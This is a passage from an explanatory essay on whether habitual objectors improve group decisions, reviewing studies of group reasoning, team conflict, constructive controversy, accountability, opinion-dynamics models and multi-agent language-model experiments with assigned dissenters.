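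Moshman and Geil's groups had five or six members. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, only 43 per cent of groups of six will include someone who can. So even if every solver had convinced the rest of their group, that wouldn't explain the groups' 75 per cent success rate. Some groups must have worked out the answer while they talked.

The cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber have a theory that would explain this. They think reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people, and that it works poorly when people reason alone because it didn't evolve for that. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier gives the example of a couple, Sarah and Martin, choosing between flats in Soho and Brooklyn. Martin prefers Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah replies that hers would be longer, and he points out that she only goes to work twice a week.

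Martin could have thought of Sarah's reply before he spoke, but she might instead have said that her new route was unsafe, or that she had put up with the longer commute for years. It was less work to offer the first argument he thought of and see what she objected to. Mercier therefore expects people to be lazy and biased when they argue for their own views. He expects them to be demanding when they judge someone else's argument, because they don't want to be misled, but also fair, because they would lose useful information if they rejected everything.

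This theory supports challenge, but it gives less support to challenging everything, because an objection is also an argument that somebody has produced, and so is likely to be lazy and biased too. The benefit comes from listeners weighing what they hear. Mercier and Landemore, in *Reasoning Is for Arguing*, say that a listener who treats an argument only as "a springboard for building counterarguments" isn't really deliberating, because the argument never had a chance to change her mind.

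### Rejecting your own argument

If people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own, they should judge one of their own more strictly when they think a stranger wrote it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). They gave 237 Americans five logic problems online. For each problem, people chose one of five answers and wrote down their reason. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument, supposedly from someone else.

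For one problem, the researchers told people they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as a stranger's. One of the two answers was always right.

Of the people who didn't notice the switch, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. The rate was 66 per cent when their original answer had been wrong and 41 per cent when it had been right.

In a second experiment, 174 people gave quick, intuitive answers, then had to justify them and could change them if they wished. On one problem, only 23 people changed their answer and 141 kept it, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. The researchers later presented people's own arguments on that problem as a stranger's. Those who didn't notice the switch rejected 69 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones.

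People were more discerning about arguments they thought were someone else's, but still not very discerning. In both experiments, they were about 1.6 times as likely to reject an argument for a wrong answer as one for a right answer, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The selective councillor in the footbridge example had a ratio of 8. If an argument has an even chance of being wrong, a rejection with a ratio of 1.6 raises that chance only to 62 per cent. People also rejected more than 40 per cent of their own correct arguments when they thought a stranger had written them.

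The switch may also have made participants look more discerning than they were. In the first experiment, the share of right answers among people who missed the switch rose from 41 to 62 per cent, but choosing between the two answers at random would have produced about 50 per cent. Those who rejected their own bad argument also saw the right answer labelled as their own, and may simply have found that answer more plausible.

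About half the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. Those participants were more likely than the others to have got the problem right. The pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic (2015) suggests that some of those who remained just weren't paying much attention. If so, we may learn little from the results about how a careful engineer would judge a colleague's calculations.

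### Asking for reasons

*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) collects chat logs from 500 small groups working on Wason's puzzle. The 1,579 participants, mostly paid online workers, answered the puzzle alone, discussed it in their groups for a few minutes, and then answered again. The share of correct answers rose from 11 to 33 per cent. In 44 per cent of the groups where somebody ended up with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Groups talked a member out of the right answer in only 4 per cent of the discussions.

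The online workers did worse than Moshman and Geil's groups, perhaps because they had little reason to try hard. In a pilot with 53 volunteers from a university psychology department, correct answers rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

Karadzhov and colleagues labelled each of the 14,003 messages by its role in the conversation. They counted 1,739 "probing" messages, which prompt discussion without adding new information. Participants used 464 of these to ask for reasons, as in "Why did you think it wasn't 8?", 490 to ask about a particular solution, and 785 to steer the conversation, for example by asking what somebody thought. They sent 2,048 messages of agreement and only 111 of disagreement, which is about one disagreement for every four or five groups.

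This understates how much people disagreed, because the researchers labelled a message as reasoning if it gave a reason, even if it also contradicted someone. But it suggests that the groups tripled their success with hardly any objections that lacked a reason.

Asking for reasons looks more promising. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) found in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* that groups that asked for reasons more often also tended to discuss a wider range of solutions. The correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.26 for questions about particular solutions, and there was no such link for messages that steered the conversation. Groups that discussed more solutions also tended to improve more, though that correlation was only 0.28.

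Part of this may just reflect how long the groups talked, since longer chats have room for more questions and solutions. The earlier paper also used the share of messages of each kind to predict which groups would improve, but its predictions were barely better than chance, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. Nobody told some groups to ask for reasons and others not to, so perhaps people who were already close to the answer asked better questions.

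### When the right answer is harder to show

Wason's puzzle suits groups unusually well, because someone who sees why the 7 matters can explain it in a sentence. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students a harder kind of logic problem, judging whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Some worked alone and others in groups of three to five. Groups were right more often than individuals when the conclusion followed (81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent), but less often when it didn't (70 per cent, compared with 74 per cent).

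Groups did worst when an invalid argument had a believable conclusion. One such argument went from the premises that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses to the conclusion that some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman who doesn't act. Individuals judged 61 per cent of such arguments correctly, but groups judged only about half correctly. Everyone agreed with the conclusion, so probably nobody wanted to challenge the argument. A habitual objector might have helped these groups, but would have challenged the valid arguments too.

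Political content may make it harder for groups to reach the right answer. Massolo and Traversi compared logic problems about everyday facts with problems about abortion. They concluded that on the factual problems groups tended to follow a member who had the right answer, while on the abortion problems they tended to follow the majority. But some of their figures fit this poorly. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group usually failed to choose the right answer on either kind of problem. It chose correctly 27 per cent of the time on the factual problems and 7 times out of 17 on the abortion ones.

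Parts of a parish council's decisions resemble logic puzzles because councillors can check the answer themselves. Any councillor who doubts that a new bridge would cost £1,500 a year can do the division. There may also be a correct argument about whether the village would miss the old bridge, but nobody can convince the others just by writing it down.

### Keeping disagreement on the task

Researchers who study teams at work distinguish relationship conflict from task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work or decision. In the 1990s, many came to believe task conflict was good for teams, and management textbooks repeated the claim. Three large meta-analyses of studies that measured both conflict and performance have since tested it.

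A 2003 meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with worse performance. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, by De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), combined 116 studies of 8,880 groups and found almost no overall link between task conflict and performance. The most recent of the three meta-analyses, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, used 268 samples and again found a negative link for task conflict, but a small one.

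| Correlation with team performance | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart, 2003 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, 2012 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −0.09 | −0.28 |

The first two meta-analyses differ partly because they covered different studies. De Dreu and Weingart had 25 results on task conflict and performance, while de Wit and colleagues had 95, including many from after 2003. The effect of task conflict varies so much between studies that adding new ones can easily shift the average.

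Much of this variation seems to depend on whether arguments about the work come with personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart split the studies they analysed by how closely task conflict and relationship conflict went together. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 where that link was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. De Wit and colleagues also found that task conflict was more positively related to performance when it was less tied to relationship conflict. The relationship was also more positive among top managers, and in studies that measured financial results or decision quality instead of overall performance.

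Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern for friction. Their average correlation between task conflict and team performance, −0.09, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in performance between teams. The correlation also varies widely, and they estimate that its true value lies between −0.48 and 0.30 in 80 per cent of settings. If these correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four settings out of ten, compared with about one in seven for relationship conflict. UIC Business, the business school where Yuan works, titled its article about the research *The Myth of Productive Conflict*. That title goes too far, because productive conflict seems to be fairly common, though less common than the textbooks implied.

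These findings don't show that arguing makes teams worse. Most of the studies only asked people how much conflict their team had, and failing can itself cause a team to argue. De Dreu and Weingart suspect that this explains much of their result, since disagreement often helps in experiments that create it, as it did in Schulz-Hardt's experiment with the pilots. Yuan and colleagues found more negative correlations when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. We would expect this if a bad month made people gloomy about both.

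Findings also depend on how researchers measure disagreement. The most common questionnaire, by the organisational psychologist Karen Jehn, includes items such as how often people disagree about their work. A council with five well-informed opinions about the bridge could get the same score as a council with one member who objects to everything. A newer questionnaire by Kristin Behfar and colleagues focuses more on whether members debate the pros and cons of different views. Studies using it found more favourable results for task conflict and a weaker link between task conflict and friction. So how often people disagree may matter less than whether they weigh evidence when they do.

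A habitual objector could plausibly turn disagreement about the work into personal friction. A treasurer who hears one objection to her figures will probably think about the figures, but by the tenth she may be thinking about the man who keeps objecting. The meta-analyses don't track individual members, so they can't confirm this. But De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which disagreement about the work was less likely to come with personal friction when team members trusted each other, and it is hard to keep trusting someone who would have objected whatever you said.

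### Wanting the same outcome

People who trust each other usually think they are working towards the same thing. De Dreu and Weingart mention research by Dean Tjosvold and others in which task conflict went with better performance, better relationships and more satisfied customers when team members saw their goals as cooperative. They also cite an experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst, in which people thought more flexibly and creatively when they expected a cooperative negotiation, and less so when they expected a hostile one. The negotiation hadn't started, so the difference came from the expectation alone. Someone who expects to face a habitual objector may likewise think less flexibly before the meeting begins.

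David and Roger Johnson, brothers who taught at the University of Minnesota, built a procedure around cooperative disagreement and called it constructive controversy. It was mainly meant for classrooms, but a parish council could use it like this:

1. Two councillors prepare the best case they can for repairing the footbridge, and two others prepare the best case for replacing it.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other pair listens and takes notes.
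3. The pairs argue. They attack each other's evidence and defend their own.
4. They swap sides, and each pair presents the other's case as convincingly as it can.
5. All four stop arguing for a side and write a joint recommendation based on the best arguments they have heard.

Constructive controversy has no winner, because the four councillors have to agree on a recommendation. A debate would stop after the third step, and a judge would name a winner. Swapping sides also makes it difficult to object to a case without understanding it. A councillor who has argued all evening that nobody can predict a river will have to explain convincingly why the engineer thinks he can.

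The Johnsons reviewed many experiments on the method and reported that students who used it learned and remembered more than students in groups that tried to agree quickly. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations, which would put the average student who used the method ahead of about three quarters of the other group. The advantage over debate was smaller, roughly 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on the review. They also found that students who used the method reasoned better, understood opposing views better and liked each other more.

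These are large effects, but the Johnsons invented the method and trained teachers to use it, and they and their collaborators ran many of the experiments and did the reviews. Tjosvold, who did much of the research in workplaces, had studied at Minnesota himself. People who believe in a method may teach it more energetically than the alternative. The experiments also mostly measured learning, such as how well pupils understood the arguments over whether wolves should be a protected species, and pupils can learn a great deal without their group reaching a better decision.

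Constructive controversy also assigns people their positions, and Nemeth found that a devil's advocate was less effective when the role was assigned. The two findings don't directly conflict, because Nemeth compared an assigned dissenter with a sincere one, while the Johnsons compared their method with debate and with avoiding disagreement. In their method everybody has an assigned role, so nobody is singled out, and in the last step people say what they really think. Still, nobody knows whether it would do better than a council whose members sincerely disagreed.

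A shared goal isn't always necessary. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, had people work on Wason's puzzle by competing in auctions instead of talking in groups. The competitors learned as much as the cooperating groups, and both applied what they learned to new problems. This seems to conflict with the behaviour of the French students, who held back clues when they were racing each other to identify a culprit. The difference may be that the auctions gave people feedback through their winnings and pooled their information, since each bid reveals something about what the bidder believes, while the students could keep clues to themselves. Most meetings have no such mechanism, so a council still has to rely on its members wanting to share what they know.

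### Challenging people before they commit themselves

The timing of a challenge also matters. In psychology, "accountability" means expecting that you may have to justify your beliefs or actions to someone. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it could make people think harder, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people about political questions such as capital punishment. Some expected to justify their views to a liberal, some to a conservative, and some to a person whose views they didn't know. People who knew what their audience thought tended to shift their own views towards it. People who didn't know, and hadn't yet given an opinion, thought in more complicated and self-critical ways, considering objections to their own view and looking for ways to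 balance the two sides. But people who gave their opinion before learning that they would have to justify it mostly looked for reasons why they had been right.

In an earlier experiment, Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case. Evidence that came early usually had too much influence on their verdicts, but not when people knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them afterwards didn't help, because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly.

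Lerner and Tetlock concluded from experiments like these that people think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy, and have a legitimate reason for asking. It helps if people have to justify how they reached a judgement, and not just its outcome.

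Even then, accountability can't give people knowledge they lack. It can correct mistakes that come from not thinking hard enough, but it can make some other mistakes worse. People who expect to justify a prediction may pay more attention to irrelevant details, perhaps because they worry that someone will ask about anything they left out.

A defender of constant objection could argue that expecting a habitual objector makes people think more carefully before they speak. Habryka found that some people praised LessWrong because it forced them to get their arguments together, and a few known objectors may have contributed to that pressure. An engineer who expects questions might well send a diver down to check before the meeting.

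But the habitual objector meets only some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The engineer may not know the objector's own view of the bridge, which should help. However, she knows he will object to any figure, so a better estimate won't spare her the argument. She may also doubt that he cares about accuracy or has a good reason for asking. And he usually objects after she has given her figure in public, when people tend to defend what they have said. If she expects a pointless argument whatever she does, she may prepare to defend her estimate instead of improving it.

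Asking early avoids some of this. If the council tells the engineer in January that it will ask how she checked the piers, she can change her plans for the February inspection without embarrassment. If it first asks in March, after she has recommended repair, she has a reason to argue that nobody needed to look below the waterline.

### A working procedure

A group facing an important decision could combine these conditions into a short procedure. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

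| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Before anyone gives an opinion, the chair tells members that they will have to explain how they reached it. She keeps her own preference to herself. | Yes, in laboratory experiments on individuals |
| 2. Each member privately writes down a preference and the facts behind it, and the group then compares the lists. | Partly. Groups whose members start with different preferences often decide better, but this doesn't test the written lists |
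| 3. The group picks out the load-bearing claims and checks any that a calculation, a document or an inspection could settle. | Not as a step, though groups do well on puzzles whose answers people can show to be right |
| 4. For the remaining claims, members ask for reasons before they object. When they do object, they say what would satisfy them. | Asking for reasons goes with discussing more solutions, but nobody has shown that it causes this. The rest is untested |
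| 5. If two options still have support, members prepare a case for each, argue, swap sides and write a joint recommendation. | Yes, mostly with students and mostly by the people who developed the method |
| 6. The group records what new information would make it reopen the question, and then moves on. | No |

The council wouldn't need every step for every decision. If the diver finds rotten piers in step 3, nobody has to spend an evening arguing for repair. If the piers are sound but the councillors still disagree about whether a £60,000 bridge would be better for the village, the fifth step may be worth an evening.

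## How many habitual objectors can a group use?

Sabien thinks a city needs one or two people like Socrates but suffers if many others copy them. Nobody has tested this on cities, but physicists, philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of groups whose members disagree. The models give different answers, mainly because their assumptions differ about why people disagree and whether evidence can change their minds.

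### Contrarians who ignore the evidence

The simplest model, from physics, is described in *Contrarian Deterministic Effect* (Galam, 2004). A large population chooses between two options, such as repairing or replacing a bridge. In each round, people meet in random groups of three, and all three adopt the majority view. After the groups separate, a fraction *a* of the population, the contrarians, switch to the opposite view, whatever the majority chose.

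Suppose a share *p* of the population favours repair. A group of three has a majority for repair if all three favour it, which has a probability of p³, or if exactly two do, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p). Together these come to 3p² − 2p³, which is the share that would favour repair after one round without contrarians. The contrarians remove a fraction *a* of that share and add the same fraction of everyone else, so the next share is:

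(1 − 2a)(3p² − 2p³) + a

If 60 per cent favour repair at the start, the formula gives these results:

| Contrarians | After one round | After five rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 85% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 50% |

Repair keeps a large majority with 10 per cent contrarians but loses its lead completely with 20 per cent. If the share is written as one half plus a lead *d*, the formula gives a new lead of (1 − 2a)(1.5d − 2d³). When the lead is small, d³ is negligible, so each round multiplies the lead by 1.5(1 − 2a). Meeting in threes enlarges the lead by half, and the contrarians shrink it again. The lead grows only if this multiplier is greater than 1, so *a* must be less than one-sixth. With more contrarians than that, any lead shrinks until the population is evenly split.

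When contrarians make up less than one-sixth of the population, they don't change which side wins, but they delay the outcome. If one side starts with 45 per cent support, Galam's population takes 17 rounds to settle with 10 per cent contrarians and 8 rounds with none. The threshold is higher when people meet in larger groups, about 23 per cent for groups of five and 30 per cent for groups of nine. (The paper prints 33 per cent for groups of five, but its own formula gives 23.) *Chaotic, staggered and polarized dynamics in opinion forming* describes a later version in which contrarians oppose only the side that is ahead in the whole population, and opinion can then change chaotically.

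Galam used his model to explain the nearly tied American election of 2000 and German election of 2002, and called both results inevitable. That claim is much too strong, since two parties competing for the same voters could produce close elections without any contrarians.

Nobody in the model weighs evidence about the bridge. Contrarians switch sides regardless, and everyone else copies the people they meet. The threshold is therefore about agreement, and we need an assumption about which side is right to connect it to good decisions. Suppose the side that starts with 60 per cent of the group is right in 70 per cent of cases. Without contrarians, everyone joins that side, so on average 70 per cent of people end up right. With 10 per cent contrarians the average falls to 64 per cent, and with 20 per cent it falls to 50 per cent. Contrarians would raise the average if the initial majority were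 usually wrong, but choosing sides at random would also raise it.

### When objections make people think again

Galam's contrarians go along with their group and change sides afterwards, so they never make anyone defend a claim. A habitual objector at least gives people a chance to reconsider. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled this for teams of language models choosing between a right and a wrong answer.

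In the model, members who disagree with the majority around them either hide their view or state it. Those who hide it may come to believe the answer they gave instead. Those who state it may reconsider, and are more likely to when more of the others disagree with them.

Suppose that members who hide their view adopt the majority's answer half the time (0.5), and that members who reconsider are right 80 per cent of the time and wrong 20 per cent, a net correction rate of 0.6. A small minority with the right answer will then grow if members hide their disagreement less than 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or 55 per cent, of the time, and die out if they hide it more often.

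So this group has too little dissent. But this result depends on people usually getting closer to the truth when they reconsider. If they were right only half the time, the correction rate would be zero, and the minority would shrink whenever anyone hid their view.

Mansuri and colleagues didn't include a habitual objector, but their assumption suggests when one would help. If an objector makes colleagues reconsider at random, 80 per cent of them will end up right, whatever they thought before. That is a big improvement if only half were right at first, but a loss if 95 per cent were. On these figures, a parish council that hears 90 true statements for every 10 false ones would do better not to challenge them.

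The researchers also tested nine language models on four sets of tasks in which each agent held some of the facts. On three of the four, the more a team's rate of hiding disagreement exceeded its critical rate, the less discussion helped. The fourth showed no clear pattern, and agents who faced disagreement there were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

### Disagreement that produces evidence

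A group may also settle a question too early because it stops collecting evidence. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) studied this with computer simulations of scientists who learn from their own experiments and each other's. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, but that more reliable communities take longer to reach the right answer.

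In a simplified example with invented numbers, two teams of engineers are testing a new timber preservative. The old one works half the time. The new one works 60 per cent of the time, but nobody knows this yet. Each team treats five bridges and gives up on the new preservative if it works on fewer than half of them.

If the teams pool their ten results, there is a 17 per cent chance that bad luck will make them both give up. They will then go back to the old preservative and never discover their mistake. If they don't share results, each team has a 32 per cent chance of giving up, but the chance that both do is only 10 per cent. If one team carries on, it can eventually collect enough evidence to convince the other. In the meantime, the other team's bridges get the worse preservative.

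Disagreement therefore has to last long enough to produce evidence and then end. Zollman wrote in 2010 that it should not "stay around so long as to hinder the convergence to one action" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). He found that limiting what scientists hear from each other or starting them off with extreme beliefs could each help by prolonging disagreement. Doing both made it last too long, and the community did worse than with either alone.

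A scientist with extreme beliefs resembles a stubborn objector, but unlike Galam's contrarians, she will change her mind given enough evidence. Until then, she keeps testing an option that her colleagues have dropped. A councillor who objects to the new preservative but tests nothing causes the same delay without producing any evidence.

Later researchers have narrowed the claim about communication. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) showed that hearing less from colleagues helps mainly when the problem is hard, such as when two options are nearly equally good. The benefit of temporary diversity has held up better across models. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists exploring different options can also make them slower to agree on a successful one. They suggest that funding bodies could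 coordinate who studies what. A council could pay one engineer to investigate repair and another to investigate replacement, and neither would need to be stubborn.

### Working harder to persuade a sceptic

Disagreement may also affect how hard people work. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (Bonomi, 2025) presents an economic model of colleagues who disagree about whether a method is good. They work on a project over two periods. More effort makes success more likely, everyone benefits from a success, and the first success reveals how good the method is.

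Suppose Ann is sure the method is good, Bob is sure it is poor, and each knows what the other thinks. A success is worth 0.2 to each of them if the method is good and 0.1 if it is poor, and they care about both periods equally. We measure effort by how much it adds to the chance of success. If each had a partner who agreed with them, Ann's effort in the first period would be 0.20 and Bob's would be 0.10.

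When they work together, Ann puts in 0.22 of effort, because an early success would convince Bob and make him work harder later. Bob puts in 0.09, because he expects a success to disappoint Ann and make her work less. Ann's increase is larger than Bob's decrease because she expects more from the method, so she has more to gain by changing her partner's mind. Their total effort is 0.31, compared with 0.30 if each had a like-minded partner.

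The gain in this example is small, and two people like Ann would put in 0.40. Bonomi finds that disagreement raises a team's output if the team's average optimism stays the same. A manager who has to employ both optimists and pessimists should therefore pair the most optimistic with the most pessimistic. Disagreement helps more when two methods are similarly good and each person believes in a different one. Each person then works harder to prove their own method, and the two can outperform a pair who are completely confident in both methods.

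Bob is useful to Ann only because a success would change his mind. If he were going to call the method poor whatever happened, Ann would have no reason to put in more than 0.20. Bob would still put in 0.09, so their total effort would fall to 0.29, less than if each had a partner who agreed with them. Ann also has to know that Bob disagrees. If each person in a team wrongly assumed that the others shared their view, more disagreement would lower the team's output.

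Bonomi mentions the first iPhone as an anecdotal example. Steve Jobs was sceptical at first, so Apple's engineers built prototypes good enough to change his mind. They probably wouldn't have made the same effort for someone who disliked every prototype on principle.

### Stubbornness as a division of labour

Some philosophers make a similar argument about ordinary discussion. Bias towards one's own view is usually a fault in someone thinking alone, but it can help a group. If one councillor favours repair and another favours replacement, each will look for evidence the other would have missed. Together they may cover the question better than two open-minded councillors who each stop after finding the obvious points. The philosophers call this a division of epistemic labour, meaning that people share the work of finding things out, even if nobody planned it.

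If both councillors become less confident at once because they disagree, they may stop looking for evidence before either has found much. The defenders of stubbornness conclude that the benefit to the group can give each councillor a reason to stay confident. This conflicts with a common view in philosophy that you should become less confident when someone just as capable and well informed disagrees with you.

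Critics can reply that a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true. A councillor can't reasonably believe that the piers are sound just because believing it would make her a better researcher. She could instead admit she is unsure and still agree to argue for repair. That seems more honest, but Nemeth's experiments suggest that people respond less to an assigned advocate than to a sincere one.

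Either way, the argument supports including people who are stubborn about a position, and habitual objectors don't have one. The division of labour also works only if somebody eventually weighs both sides. A council of only stubborn people would collect plenty of evidence but might never use it.

### Changing the number of dissenters

Researchers can't easily vary the number of habitual objectors on real committees, but they can do something similar with language models. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave hidden profile tasks to groups of four AI agents. They varied how many agents in each group were told to take an adversarial, dissenting stance, from none to all four. The table shows the share of agents that chose the right option after discussion, for four of the five models.

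| Model | No dissenters | One | Two | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 49% | 34% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 28% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 31% | 36% | 28% |

The GPT-4.1 results fit Sabien's claim best, since one dissenter doubled accuracy and further dissenters reduced the gain. GPT-4.1 mini did best when every agent dissented. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with no dissenters, and adding just one ruined its results. So the best number of dissenters depended on how the group behaved without them.

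These figures are rough. The ablation tests used only three tasks unless Li and colleagues noted otherwise. The scores for every model except GPT-4.1 are multiples of one thirty-sixth, which suggests that each comes from nine groups. On a wider set of 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 17 per cent without dissenters, so its 89 per cent may depend a lot on which tasks were used.

The dissenters' instructions matter too. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, mixed agreeable and independent AI debaters and generally found the worst results when all of them were highly agreeable. But the differences were small. For pairs of one model, accuracy on common-sense questions ranged from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent. The most extreme "troublemaker" had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, so the study tested independence rather than automatic disagreement.

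Stubborn agents can also block agreement without persuading the others. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn cut the rate of consensus from 91 to 17 per cent for one model, but barely changed the average opinion. Galam's model would suggest a much smaller effect on agreement, although these agents stuck to one view rather than opposing whatever the others thought. Blocking agreement isn't always bad, since populations reliably came to agree on false claims with four of the eight models in the same study.

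Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested a method closer to Zollman's temporary diversity. Groups of five agents discussed a false claim, such as "eating only lemons cures cancer", and received a correction after four turns. In some groups, a program detected when messages were becoming too similar and prompted each agent to find a different flaw in the consensus. With GPT-4o mini, groups given these prompts gave up the false claim 17.7 percentage points more often. Giving the agents permanently different personas lowered the rate by 8.1 points.

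The temporary dissent made no difference with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agents produced more varied messages, but 94 per cent of a sample of their replies kept the false claim and just gave a new explanation for it, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o mini. An agent can therefore obey an instruction to disagree without questioning the claim that matters.

Li and colleagues got much better results from a procedure without special dissenters. For two rounds, every agent shared one or two facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarised the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4 to 80 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17 to 73 per cent. The facts probably mattered more than the objections, because when the researchers made every agent reveal all its facts at the start, the two models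 scored 93 and 98 per cent.
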